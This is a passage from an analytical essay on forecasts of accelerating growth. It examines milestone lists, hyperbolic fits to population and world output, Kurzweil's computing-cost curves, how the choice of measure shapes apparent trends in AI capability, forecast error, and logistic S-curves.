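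The problem didn't show in Kurzweil's version because it stopped some decades short of the present. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the month before he wrote and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that "It isn't valid to extend a log-log plot". He wrote that such a plot was meant only to show that a process had accelerated in the past, and that a forecast should plot the trend against ordinary calendar time, as he had done with the years that the telephone, television and mobile phones took to reach mass use.

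This reply gives up the chart as a source of dates, but fading memory also undermines the more modest use Kurzweil wanted to keep, since it produces the same line even without any acceleration. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) answered Kelly that "singularity" refers to the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which it is hard to see, and not to a point of infinity. That makes the forecast less absurd, but it doesn't address how the events were chosen.

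Modis questioned his own milestone list in an afterthought to his 2012 chapter. A woman had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed. People are more aware of recent events, and societies remember fewer old ones. Modis wrote that this "by itself would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones."

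### Modis's S-curve

In the main part of his work, however, Modis assumed that the crowding was real. He defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. If all the milestones are equally important, the complexity each adds is proportional to one divided by the gap that follows it. The "complexity" on his graphs therefore contains no information beyond the dates.

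He fitted two curves to these values, using each milestone's number in the sequence instead of calendar time. In the exponential version, each gap is 47% as long as the one before. Gaps that shrink this way add up to a finite time, as the doubling times of a hyperbola do, so an exponential in milestone number is a hyperbola in calendar time. After the internet, which he dated to 1995, the gaps would be 13.4 years, 6.3 years, 3 years and so on, and all later milestones would arrive within about 25 years.

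The alternative to the exponential was the slope of a logistic curve, which peaks at the curve's inflection point. It fitted somewhat better, and Modis gave it a 70% confidence level, against 30% for the exponential. The inflection point was at around 1990, so the next milestones would arrive in the 2030s, the 2070s or 2080s, and the 2140s or 2150s, as change slowed down. He also thought it defied common sense that people alive in 2026 would have seen all the change that could ever take place. Modis therefore concluded that change had just passed its fastest point, although Kurzweil used the same data to argue for a coming singularity.

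A confidence level of 30% is no reason to reject a curve, and Modis warned that his figures left out errors such as conflicting dates and the unequal importance of milestones. By 2012 he was calling the better fit and the position of the last point "weak arguments". According to *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, the data can be read either as the first half of a logistic curve or as a run-up to a singularity, and Modis favoured the logistic curve. He also made much bolder inferences, such as that the universe was about halfway through its life, with another 15 billion years to go, because a logistic curve is symmetrical.

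Modis also claimed support from Richard Coren's list of 13 transitions, which a logistic curve with a midpoint around 1860 fitted almost perfectly. But the list's dates for printing and digital computing count back from 2140, so the end point was already set before Modis fitted the curve.

In an update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* written about twenty years later, Modis noted that the exponential, one of his two forecasts, had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018 and that none had appeared. This counts against the exponential, but Modis had also made the rival forecast, and he decided what qualified as a milestone.

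His newer list fits the S-curve less well. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis 2026) uses 14 milestones, from the control of fire to artificial intelligence, which he dates to 2023. This puts 28 years between the internet and AI. The shortest gap predicted by the 2002 logistic curve was about 38 years, while the exponential predicted 13. By Modis's own dates, milestones kept arriving faster after the date when he had said they would begin to slow.

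The new logistic fit puts the peak between the internet and AI, and the next cluster of milestones around 2050. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, dated that cluster to 2050–2052 and expected complexity to decline soon. The peak again falls beside the newest milestone on the list, as it did in 2002. An S-curve fitted to this kind of data can have a peak that is always near, like the singularity of a hyperbola.

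### Panov, Korotayev and the fitted dates

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a separate list of 20 turning points, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc. Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run history with mathematical models, reanalysed the events behind Kurzweil's chart in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*. Fits in this literature give the rate at which milestones arrive as 2.054/(2029 − t) for the Modis–Kurzweil series and 1.886/(2027 − t) for Panov's.

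Two milestone lists give singularity dates only two years apart, but the lists aren't independent. Both include the Cambrian explosion, stone tools, the control of fire, agriculture, writing, the thinkers of the first millennium BC and the industrial revolution. Their compilers also lived at the same time, and fading memory would make any two lists from the same period point to roughly the same date. Fading memory therefore explains the agreement at least as well as a law of history does.

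Korotayev was impressed by how accurately simple functions describe billions of years of evolution, but he read the singularity point as an inflection, after which the pace of global change will slow. His position on the long run is close to Modis's, though he starts from a hyperbola. In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (2024), he also separated out a cosmic phase, lasting a few billion years after the Big Bang, in which development decelerated. This is hard to reconcile with Modis's 2002 hypothesis that a single law had held since the beginning.

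Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, refitted hyperbolas to both lists. They obtained 2058 ± 18 years for the Modis–Kurzweil series and 2016 ± 3 for Panov's, so the gap between the dates grew from two years to 42. They attributed the change from earlier results to different fitting techniques and concluded that a reliable estimate of the date is almost impossible.

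This is because they required each hyperbola to pass through the last gap they used, so the singularity date is the start of that gap plus its length divided by a fitted constant, β. For the Modis–Kurzweil series, the last gap is 45 years and β is 0.513, which gives 1970 + 45/0.513, or 2058. Dating the last milestone ten years earlier would make the singularity date about twenty years earlier, 2038.

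Modis counted the ages in his milestone list back from 2000, but Bellina and colleagues counted them back from 2020, which wrongly puts DNA and the transistor in 1970 and the internet in 2015. Correcting this moves their singularity from 2058 to about 2038, a shift larger than their stated error. The date they got from Panov's list had already passed when they published, and they took this as a sign of how arbitrary such dates are.

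They also ran the growth law forward one milestone at a time. This put the next milestones in 2045 and 2065, and the calculation continued past the singularity date without diverging. Real milestones also occur one at a time, so they think the singularity is an artifact of the continuous approximation and is little guide to when growth will slow.

### Population before anyone counted

Most long-run population series rely on the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. They drew a population curve for each region from whatever censuses, tax records and histories survived, then added the regions together. The evidence is good for some places, such as China, where a census in AD 2 counted nearly 60 million people. Most of the world has nothing comparable from that date, and McEvedy and Jones admitted that their treatment of early periods was hypothetical.

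Published estimates of the world's population in the year 1, which the US Census Bureau has collected in a table, range from 170 million to 400 million. All of them are far above the 95 million that the 1960 hyperbola gives. The range for the year 1000 is narrower, from about 250 million to 345 million.

The disagreement affects growth even more than size. McEvedy and Jones estimate that the population rose by 56% during the first millennium, to 265 million. The French demographer Jean-Noël Biraben estimates about 250 million at both the start and the end. Testing whether growth speeds up as population rises requires knowing the growth rate when the population was small, and these estimates of it range from zero to about 0.04% a year.

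Interpolation can then hide interruptions in growth. A researcher who has only McEvedy and Jones's figures for the years 1 and 1000 might join them with an exponential, which gives 212 million for the year 500. Their figure for 500 is 190 million, the same as for 200, so the curve hides three centuries without growth. Their series also falls from 360 million to 350 million during the fourteenth century, the time of the Black Death, and is flat from 1600 to 1650. Fitting the series only at widely spaced dates makes the acceleration look steady, although the fuller series shows several interruptions.

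Filling the gaps with yearly values also makes a fit and its dates look more precise than they are, because interpolation adds no new evidence. If a statistician treats a thousand values interpolated from ten estimates as independent, the standard errors come out about ten times too small.

### Output before national accounts

Estimates of gross world product (GWP), the total economic output of the world in a year, add a second layer of guesswork because they multiply estimated population by estimated income per head. The economist Angus Maddison did this country by country, in 1990 dollars adjusted for differences in prices. His figures from 1820 onwards draw on a good deal of historical work on national output, but he had little evidence for the first millennium. He took $400 a year as bare subsistence and assigned most of the world that amount or slightly more. *The World Economy: A Millennial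 Perspective* (2001) gives an average income per person of $444 in the year 1 and $435 in the year 1000. Because income per head barely changes, the curve for world output in these centuries is nearly the population curve multiplied by a constant.

In *Estimating World GDP* (1998), the economic historian Brad DeLong inferred income per head from population growth for the period before modern income estimates begin. He relied on the Malthusian assumption that better-off people have more surviving children. He also allowed for new goods, such as electric light, whose benefits ordinary price indices tend to miss. This adjustment made the rise in income per head since 1800 about four times larger than in the usual figures. Because the modern level is known, the adjustment lowers all the earlier figures.

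| Series | Year 1 | Year 1000 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population, 1960 hyperbola | 95 million | 187 million | 97% |
| Population, McEvedy and Jones | 170 million | 265 million | 56% |
| Population, Maddison | 231 million | 268 million | 16% |
| Output, Maddison | $103 billion | $117 billion | 14% |
| Output, DeLong | $18.5 billion | $35.3 billion | 91% |

DeLong's estimate of world output in the year 1 is less than a fifth of Maddison's. Nearly all of the gap comes from income per head, which is about $109 in DeLong's series and $444 in Maddison's. DeLong's preferred series also includes an extra factor of four in growth since 1800 to account for new goods such as light bulbs. This makes the recent part of the curve much steeper relative to the earlier part, which strengthens the appearance of super-exponential growth. There may be good reasons for the correction, but a hyperbola fitted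 to this series partly reflects DeLong's judgement about the value of new goods.

The Malthusian link can build a curve into the data more directly. Suppose population N follows a hyperbola with r = 2, so its growth rate is kN, and a researcher sets income per head at c plus d times the growth rate. Income per head is then c + dkN, and total output is cN + dkN². As N grows, output becomes roughly proportional to N² and rises to infinity on the same date as population. A second researcher who plots output against population will find this relationship and may mistake it for a discovery about economies, when it came from the assumption used to construct the series.

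Bellina and colleagues use such a square law to model world output, citing work in which output closely tracks the square of population. Where researchers estimated early output from population, the early part of that agreement is not independent evidence for the law.

Their own output series has a more basic problem. They added together the figures for all 169 countries in the Maddison Project Database from the year 700 to 2018. The database covers far fewer countries in 700 than in 2018, and they describe no correction for this, so their total can jump whenever a new country enters. Their total for 2018 is 3.4 million billion dollars, about thirty times actual world output. Dividing 3.4 million by 169 gives about 20,000, which would be a plausible average income per head in dollars, so they may have added up national incomes per head by mistake. The fitted singularity date is 2048, with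 a stated error of less than half a year.

Bellina and colleagues' population fit, which uses data from the year 1000 to 2020, gives a date of 2084 ± 0.6 years. They tied the curve to the actual population in 2020 and checked it against the growth that followed. The curve implies growth of about 120 million people a year in its first years, but the actual average from 2020 to 2023 was about 75 million. They describe the two figures as aligned, though the first is 60% higher. The stated error of seven months doesn't account for this gap or for possible errors in the estimates for the early centuries. Ben Garfinkel raised the same concern about early estimates in the series David Roodman used to model world output.

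## Choosing the measure: computing cost and other technology metrics

Engineers have recorded the speed and price of calculating machines since the nineteenth century, so the data on computing are much better than those on ancient populations. But a forecaster still has to decide what to count as progress, and that decision can make the same history look exponential, super-exponential or neither.

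### Kurzweil's computing curve

Kurzweil's case for accelerating returns rests more on computing than on his milestone chart. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots how many calculations per second 1,000 dollars would buy, adjusted for inflation, for 49 machines from across the twentieth century. Kurzweil preferred this measure to the number of transistors on a chip, which doubles about every two years under Moore's law. Calculations per dollar also reflect improvements in computer design and can be measured for machines without transistors.

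His list runs from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. In his account, each type of hardware eventually runs out of room for improvement and another replaces it. He expected ordinary chips to reach their limit by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

On a logarithmic axis the points curved upwards. Kurzweil estimated that computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He fitted a double exponential:

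calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula gives 10⁻⁵ calculations per second for 1900, or one every 28 hours, and 2.5 billion per second for 2000. The growth rate rises 3.4-fold per century, or about 1.2% a year, so the doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000. If extended forward, the curve reaches 10¹⁶ calculations per second, roughly Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain, in 2023 and the equivalent of all human brains in about 2049.

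### Why he chose A log A

Kurzweil also tried to explain the bend. He assumed that computing power is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. These assumptions give only exponential growth. To get faster growth, he multiplied the rate of learning by spending on computation, which he assumed was also growing exponentially. The relative growth rate of knowledge is then proportional to spending, so knowledge grows as a double exponential.

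The solution in the 2001 essay is wrong. The final formula raises a constant to a power proportional to t², so the growth rate rises linearly rather than exponentially. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, corrects this.

A bigger problem is that spending on computing rose far more than the growth rate did. The model requires both to rise by the same factor, but the growth rate in the fitted curve rose only 3.4-fold over the twentieth century. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) estimates that manufacturers had built only about 8,200 calculating machines in all by 1900, while Kurzweil's appendix puts spending on computation at about a trillion dollars a year by 2005. If spending drove the acceleration, each extra dollar must have added far less than the model assumes.

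The appendix also derives the same curve without relying on spending. A network such as the internet becomes more valuable to each user as it grows, but not in proportion to its size. If its value to each of n users is proportional to log n, its total value is proportional to n log n. Kurzweil used the same form for the growth of knowledge, dW/dt = W + W ln W, which produces a double exponential.

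Kurzweil rejected the feedback equation with r above 1 because he found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world with finite matter and energy, and he thought the data matched a double exponential anyway. Ord, who reached the A log A form before learning that Kurzweil had proposed it, gives a case where it might hold for AI. If A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution is proportional to log A, total progress is proportional to A log A. He adds that growth would take this form only under narrow conditions, and that any tendency for ideas to get harder to find could easily change it.

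Kurzweil's network argument is about a network's value to its users, and he gave no reason why engineers should learn at a rate that follows the same formula. His objection to curves that reach infinity doesn't favour the double exponential either. That curve stays finite, but it eventually passes any physical limit, so finite resources also rule it out in the long run.

An A log A growth law also depends on the unit of A in a way that a power law does not. Measuring A in units a thousand times smaller adds 6.9 to its natural logarithm, which adds a term proportional to A to the law. The −11 in Kurzweil's formula sets the unit. The logarithm of computing power grows exactly exponentially only if the unit is 10⁻¹¹ calculations per second per $1,000, a value that came from the fit.

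### Independent measurements to 2005

Nordhaus collected prices and speeds for 253 devices and set the speed of manual calculation to one. He found that performance had improved on manual calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard he used. An earlier version of the work, *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001), estimated that performance improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War, or one doubling every 30 years, and grew 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, or one doubling every 1.6 years.

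In Kurzweil's formula, computing power per dollar rises about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940. One likely reason for the gap between this figure and Nordhaus's estimate is that Nordhaus included labour in the cost of a calculation. In a test the Burroughs company published in 1909, a clerk with an adding machine added a column of figures six times as fast as one without, but the employer still had to pay the clerk.

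Growth speeds up in both Nordhaus's and Kurzweil's series, but Nordhaus's has a sharp break around the Second World War, while Kurzweil's is a smooth curve. A single break is no reason to expect further acceleration. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* includes another series, by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in which instructions per second per dollar rise tenfold every 5.6 years. Its growth was slower in the 1970s and 1980s and then faster, so it didn't accelerate steadily.

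Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) made the most careful statistical test in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They took six series on the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which reach back to the nineteenth century. They kept only the record-setting value at each date and fitted a family of curves in which y^λ changes linearly with time. The case λ = 0 is an exponential, and a negative λ gives a hyperbola with feedback exponent r = 1 − λ in the growth equation.

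In all six series λ was negative by a statistically significant amount, so Nagy and colleagues rejected the exponential. They could not say what should replace it, because besides the hyperbola, a double exponential and a pair of exponentials joined at a break also fitted well. The curves were close together over the period with data but diverged widely afterwards. On the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters, the pair of exponentials did better than the hyperbola in five of the six series and the double exponential did worse than the hyperbola in four, but the differences were too small to be conclusive. The errors in the singularity dates were too large for the dates to be useful.

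Nagy and colleagues doubted that the joined exponentials would predict the future, because a model that allows two trends gives no reason to rule out a third. They also warned that a model can fit past data well and still predict later data poorly. Their series came from a compilation published in 2006, so any test of the bend has to use data from later years.

### Computing since 2005

By 2024 Kurzweil had changed his description of the trend. *The Singularity is Nearer* shows computing power per dollar from 1939 to 2023 as "a roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which is ordinary exponential growth. It puts the gain since his 2005 book at about 11,200-fold, or one doubling every 1.3 years over 18 years. The 2001 formula gives about 220,000-fold over the same period, or one doubling a year.

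| Source | Period | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | century before the Second World War | about 30 |
| Nordhaus | 1940–2001 | 1.6 |
| Kurzweil's 2001 formula | 1939–2005 | 1.65 |
| Kurzweil's 2001 formula | 2005–2023 | 1.0 |
| Kurzweil's 2024 data | 1939–2005 | 1.5 |
| Kurzweil's 2024 data | 2005–2023 | 1.3 |

According to the formula, the growth rate after 2005 should have been about 60% higher than the 1939–2005 average, but in Kurzweil's own later data it was about 12% higher. *Halfway to the Singularity* points out that the best machine of 2023 was two orders of magnitude below the 10¹⁶ he had forecast. The later figures use 2023 dollars, which buy less than 2001 dollars, but inflation accounts for less than a factor of two of the gap.

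Others doubt there was a shortfall. *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* adds a 2023 graphics card to Kurzweil's old plot and finds the trend "essentially unabated". However, a gap of two powers of ten is easy to miss on a plot that covers more than twenty. The same post disputes analyses that put the doubling time of price-performance at two to three years. At that pace, price-performance would grow between 64-fold and 512-fold in 18 years, far less than Kurzweil's 11,200-fold.

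Much of the disagreement comes from what counts as a calculation. *Moore's Law over 125 years* (2023) extends Kurzweil's curve using only the best machine at each date. This leaves out thousands of others, including everything Intel had made in the previous 13 years. The best machines changed from general-purpose processors to graphics chips and then to chips designed for neural networks. Graphics and neural-network chips reach their top speeds only on work that splits into many small pieces, so office spreadsheets sped up far less than the chart suggests.

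Kurzweil had allowed for such a switch in 2001, when he wrote that his figures from 2000 onwards assumed neural-network calculations, which he thought were at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary ones. His forecast still missed. Nordhaus also had to change his measure. For prewar machines he used the time taken to add two numbers, and for recent decades he used a suite of demanding programs. Even with a generous definition, the bend that made Kurzweil's curve a double exponential had almost disappeared after 2005.

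### Calendar time or cumulative production

The choice of horizontal axis matters too. Under the general form of Moore's law, the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, it falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, a measure of experience, doubles.

Devendra Sahal explained why Wright's law and Moore's law can look alike. If cumulative production grows exponentially, X = X₀e^(gt), and cost follows Wright's law, c = BX^(−w), then c = BX₀^(−w)e^(−wgt). Cost therefore falls at the fixed annual rate wg, as in Moore's law. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) found that production in their data grew so close to exponentially that the two laws forecast almost equally well.

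The laws make different predictions when the growth rate of production changes. If costs fall by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and cumulative production doubles every two years, costs fall by about 10% a year. If it starts to double every year, costs fall by 20% a year. The trend then accelerates when plotted against time but stays on the same straight line when plotted against cumulative production. An analyst who sees only the plot against time may mistake a boom in investment for a law of acceleration, and so not expect the trend to slow when investment levels off.

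### How the vertical axis sets the shape

Computing cost, measured in calculations per dollar, has a natural zero, and a doubling means that a dollar buys twice as many calculations. Most measures of AI capability have no natural zero and no clear meaning for a doubling. An analyst can turn any rising curve on such a measure into any other by relabeling the vertical axis while keeping every system in the same order. For example, the analyst can make a series grow hyperbolically by giving each level of capability the value that the hyperbola has on the date when AI reached that level.

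The Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely used measure of AI progress from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores on about fifty tests into a single number using a method from intelligence testing. The method assumes that a model's score on each test depends on the model's capability minus the test's difficulty, following a logistic curve. On a test of typical steepness, a model at the same level as the test scores 50%, a model one unit higher scores 73%, and a model two units higher scores 88%. The two one-unit steps count as equal gains in capability because of the choice of curve.

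METR calculates its time horizon with nearly the same equation, but uses the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability. Linear growth in the index can therefore describe the same progress as exponential growth in the horizon. On METR's tasks, every six percentage points of added success correspond to about one doubling of the horizon.

The table shows an imaginary series of AI systems whose index rises by 15 points a year. Their horizon doubles with every five index points, which is close to the real relationship in recent years. The last column is a third measure, 60/(200 − index), which ranks the systems in the same order as the other two.

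| Year | Index | Time horizon (hours) | Third measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 155 | 8 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 170 | 64 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 185 | 512 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 200 | 4,096 | infinite |

The index grows linearly, the horizon grows exponentially, and the third measure grows hyperbolically, with a singularity in year 4. Nothing special happens to the systems in that year. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a physics term for a singularity that comes from how something is measured and disappears when it is measured differently.

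Ord calls two measures "similar" if unlimited growth in one implies unlimited growth in the other, as with a quantity and its logarithm. If one of two similar measures reaches infinity at a finite date, the other does so on the same date. Super-exponential growth need not carry over between similar measures, since the logarithm of a double exponential is only an exponential. The claim that AI progress is super-exponential therefore means little until the speaker names the measure and explains why equal steps on it matter.

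### Whether AI capability has a natural scale

Ord doubts that anyone has found the right scale for AI capability. Researchers disagree about what intelligence is, and even an agreed ranking of AI systems would not determine how far apart they should be on a scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard rating of playing strength. But Elo is logarithmic, and chess programs have improved exponentially on the underlying scale, where the ratio of two players' scores gives the odds of winning. Ord thinks it is unclear which description is better.

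Treating the time horizon as a direct measure of capability gives odd results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would have added more capability than all previous work on AI combined.

The horizon may also grow exponentially for reasons that have little to do with AI. The time a person needs for a task seems to rise exponentially as the task gets harder for them, so steady gains in an AI's ability would produce exponential gains in the length of task it can do. The horizon also depends on whose times are measured. METR's own engineers finished tasks taken from the organisation's code about ten times as fast as the people it hired to set human baselines.

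A measure's growth curve can also bend because the measure's contents change. Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon both rose faster from 2024, when AI companies began releasing models that reason step by step. At about the same time, Epoch AI's index added many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than older tests do. METR's task set combines short, simple software actions with longer projects, and progress on it speeds up at about the point where models finish the short ones. The acceleration may still be real, since the models did change, but the agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence for it than it appears.

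One reply to the claim that no axis is natural is that people pay for labour by the hour, so the hours of work an AI system can take over have a value however intelligence is defined. Another is that prices can serve as a measure, because a buyer who pays twice as much for a better model has put a number on the difference. Neither reply is conclusive. A system that can finish eight-hour tasks in a test can't necessarily do a day's work, and AI companies' revenue has grown roughly exponentially while effects on employment have been hard to detect.

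The safest approach is to forecast when an AI system will first be able to do a particular task, because that date is the same whichever axis is used. The forecast still depends on the axis, since the forecaster has to choose one on which to extend the trend as a straight line, but comparing forecasts with the actual date can show which choice was better.

### Putting an error on a technology trend

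A trend in a well-defined measure still needs an error estimate, and the scatter of points around a fitted curve underestimates the error. *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2016) treats Moore's law as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of cost changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so an unusually good year shifts the whole later path, and costs don't return to a fixed line.

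The forecaster estimates the drift from the last m years and projects it τ years ahead. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, the future shocks contribute K²τ to the variance of the forecast error. The error in the estimated drift contributes K²τ²/m, because an error in the yearly rate accumulates over the forecast. The standard deviation of the forecast error is therefore K√(τ + τ²/m). It grows with the square root of the horizon for short forecasts, and almost in proportion to the horizon once τ is much longer than m.

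With K = 0.2, or about 20% scatter a year, and 20 years of data, one standard deviation of forecast error is a factor of 1.2 after one year, 2.2 after ten, 3.5 after twenty and 9 after forty. Farmer and Lafond tested the method on records of 53 technologies by forecasting from past dates and comparing the forecasts with what followed. They also found that shocks in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction, which widens the errors further. After adjusting for this, they found that the errors for very different technologies followed nearly the same distribution.

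The model assumes constant drift, so it cannot predict acceleration, but it shows how much apparent acceleration chance can produce. If K is 0.2 and the drift stays constant, the growth rates measured in two successive decades will differ by up to 0.18 a year, in natural logarithms, about 95% of the time. A fall in doubling time from 1.7 years to 1.2 is within that range. Nagy and colleagues allowed for correlated errors in their 2011 test, but assumed that the correlation fades and that technology returns to its curve. If shocks are permanent, long bends arise more easily by chance, and the evidence against the exponential is weaker than their test suggests.

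Kurzweil's formula overestimated the growth in computing power per dollar between 2005 and 2023 by a factor of 20. By the same arithmetic, with K = 0.2 and a century of data behind the fit, one standard deviation over 18 years is a factor of 2.5, so the forecast was off by more than three standard deviations. The yearly scatter would have to be above 0.3 for the error to fall within two. An ordinary exponential that kept the formula's growth rate for 2000 would have predicted a 31,000-fold gain, which is too high by a factor of 2.8, or about one standard deviation.

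## Comparing with S-curves

Kurzweil's computing forecast missed because the acceleration faded, although growth continued. A common objection to accelerating curves is that growth itself will fade, because nothing grows for ever and every such curve is the early part of an S-curve. This is almost certainly right in the long run, but a forecaster also needs to know how high the ceiling is or when the curve will bend, and early data give very little information about either.

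### Fitting a logistic curve

Pierre-François Verhulst published the logistic equation, dA/dt = kA(1 − A/M), in 1838 to correct the assumption that populations grow exponentially. If the data run well past the inflection point, an analyst can fit the curve by least squares to estimate the ceiling M.

If the ceiling is already known, there is an easier way. Let f = A/M be the fraction of the ceiling reached so far. The logistic solution then gives

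ln(f/(1 − f)) = k(t − t_m),

where t_m is the date of the inflection point. Plotted against time, the left-hand side is a straight line with slope k that crosses zero at t_m.

*A Simple Substitution Model of Technological Change* (Fisher and Pry, 1971) made this plot a standard tool of technology forecasting. Fisher and Pry studied products that replace older ones doing the same job, with f as the new product's market share. They measured the speed of replacement by the takeover time, which is how long f takes to rise from 10% to 90%. In that time f/(1 − f) rises from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, so the takeover time is (ln 81)/k, or about 4.4/k.

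Their 17 cases lay close to straight lines. Detergent took about nine years to replace soap in the United States, so k was about 0.5 a year. Margarine took more than half a century to replace butter, so k was about 0.08.

The method worked because Fisher and Pry knew the ceiling in advance, since no product can take more than 100% of its market. Even so, a replacement can stop partway. Synthetic rubber was one of their cases, but natural rubber later regained part of the market and still makes up nearly half of world rubber consumption.

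### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

Nobody knows the ceiling for population, computing power per dollar or AI capability. To see how much early data can tell us about it, compare a logistic curve A with the exponential E that it follows at the very start. The logistic solution can be written as A = E/(1 + E/M), which rearranges to

1 − A/E = A/M.

A logistic curve falls below the exponential that matches its early growth by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached. The logistic is 1% lower at 1% of the ceiling, 5% lower at 5%, and 50% lower at the inflection point, which is at half the ceiling.

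The 1960 population estimates scattered by about 7% around their fitted curve. With that much scatter, a 5% gap is easy to miss. If an analyst measures the gap as 5%, give or take 7 percentage points, the true gap could be anything from zero to 12%, and the ceiling anywhere from eight times the present level to infinity.

In practice the problem is worse, because the analyst doesn't know the matching exponential and has to fit one to the same data. With ten measurements spaced one doubling time apart, the last at 5% of the ceiling, the best-fitting exponential grows slightly more slowly than the matching one and passes only about 2% above the final point.

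The table shows three quantities with the same matching exponential. One has no ceiling, and the other two have ceilings of 10,000 and 1,000.

| Doubling times from now | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 49.8 | 47.6 |
| 2 | 200 | 196 | 167 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 1,379 | 615 |
| 10 | 51,200 | 8,366 | 981 |

Today the highest and lowest differ by 5%. Ten doubling times later they differ by a factor of 52.

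Fisher and Pry's plot doesn't help here. When f is small, ln(f/(1 − f)) is almost equal to ln A − ln M, so choosing a different ceiling M moves the line up or down but hardly bends it. If A goes from 10 to 20 to 40, the plotted value rises by 0.70 and then 0.71 with a ceiling of 1,000, and by 0.69 and then 0.70 with a ceiling of 10,000, so both lines look straight.

The ceiling can remain uncertain even after growth has visibly slowed. *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* multiplies the 1960 population equation by 1 − (N/M)^μ, where N is the population, M is the ceiling, and μ controls how abruptly growth slows near the ceiling. Several parameter choices fit the population data reasonably well. With r = 2, the growth rate peaks when N = M/(1 + μ)^(1/μ). The actual rate peaked in 1963, when the population was about 3.2 billion. If μ = 1, the ceiling is therefore 6.4 billion, which the world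 passed in about 2004. As μ approaches zero, the ceiling approaches 8.7 billion. A plain logistic curve instead estimates the ceiling from the year in which the population grew by the most people. That was around 1990, when the population was about 5.3 billion, which implies a ceiling of 10.6 billion.

### Pearl and Reed's ceiling for the United States

In 1920 the biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed rediscovered Verhulst's curve and applied it to the United States, in *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States since 1790 and Its Mathematical Representation*. They had 13 censuses, from 1790 to 1910, and made the curve pass through the counts for 1790, 1850 and 1910, which is enough to determine its three parameters. In millions of people, the result was

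N = 197.27/(1 + 67.3e^(−0.0313(t − 1780))).

Pearl and Reed's curve had a ceiling of 197 million and an inflection point in April 1914. Their data ended just before that point, at 47% of the supposed ceiling, so they were in a much better position than someone looking at the first 5% of a curve.

| Census | Pearl and Reed's curve (millions) | Actual population (millions) | Curve compared with census |
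|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | 105.7 | 2% above |
| 1930 | 122.4 | 122.8 | 0.3% below |
| 1940 | 136.3 | 131.7 | 4% above |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 150.7 | 1% below |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 179.3 | 11% below |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 203.3 | 17% below |
| 2020 | 190.3 | 331.4 | 43% below |

For thirty years the curve was never off by more than 4%. Then the baby boom after the Second World War pushed the population above it. The country passed the curve's ceiling of 197 million in 1966 or 1967 and kept growing, partly because of higher immigration. The curve's accuracy up to 1950 had been little evidence that its ceiling was right. The 1960 hyperbola also looked accurate for decades before it failed, but it predicted too much growth rather than too little.

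An exponential would have done worse. At the growth rate of 1900–1910, the population would have been about 197 million in 1950 and 750 million in 2020, more than twice the actual figure. Pearl and Reed correctly saw that growth was slowing but set the ceiling too low. Verhulst made the same mistake in 1845, when he put the ceiling for his own country, Belgium, at about 6.6 million people. Belgium now has nearly 12 million.

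### How S-curves stack

A predicted ceiling can also be wrong because something new starts to grow. Scott Alexander's blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) uses the airspeed record as an example of successive sigmoids, or S-curves. Propellers, turbojets and ramjets in turn improved quickly and then approached a limit. The record reached about 3,500 km/h in 1976 and has stood since, because nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

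A series of S-curves can add up to an exponential. Suppose a new technology arrives every ten years, with a ceiling ten times as high as the last one's. Each technology levels off, but the total grows about tenfold per decade, doubling roughly every three years. On a logarithmic scale, the total looks like a straight line with ripples. If the intervals between arrivals shrink, the total is super-exponential. If each interval is shorter than the last by a fixed fraction, the total approaches a singularity, as a hyperbola does.

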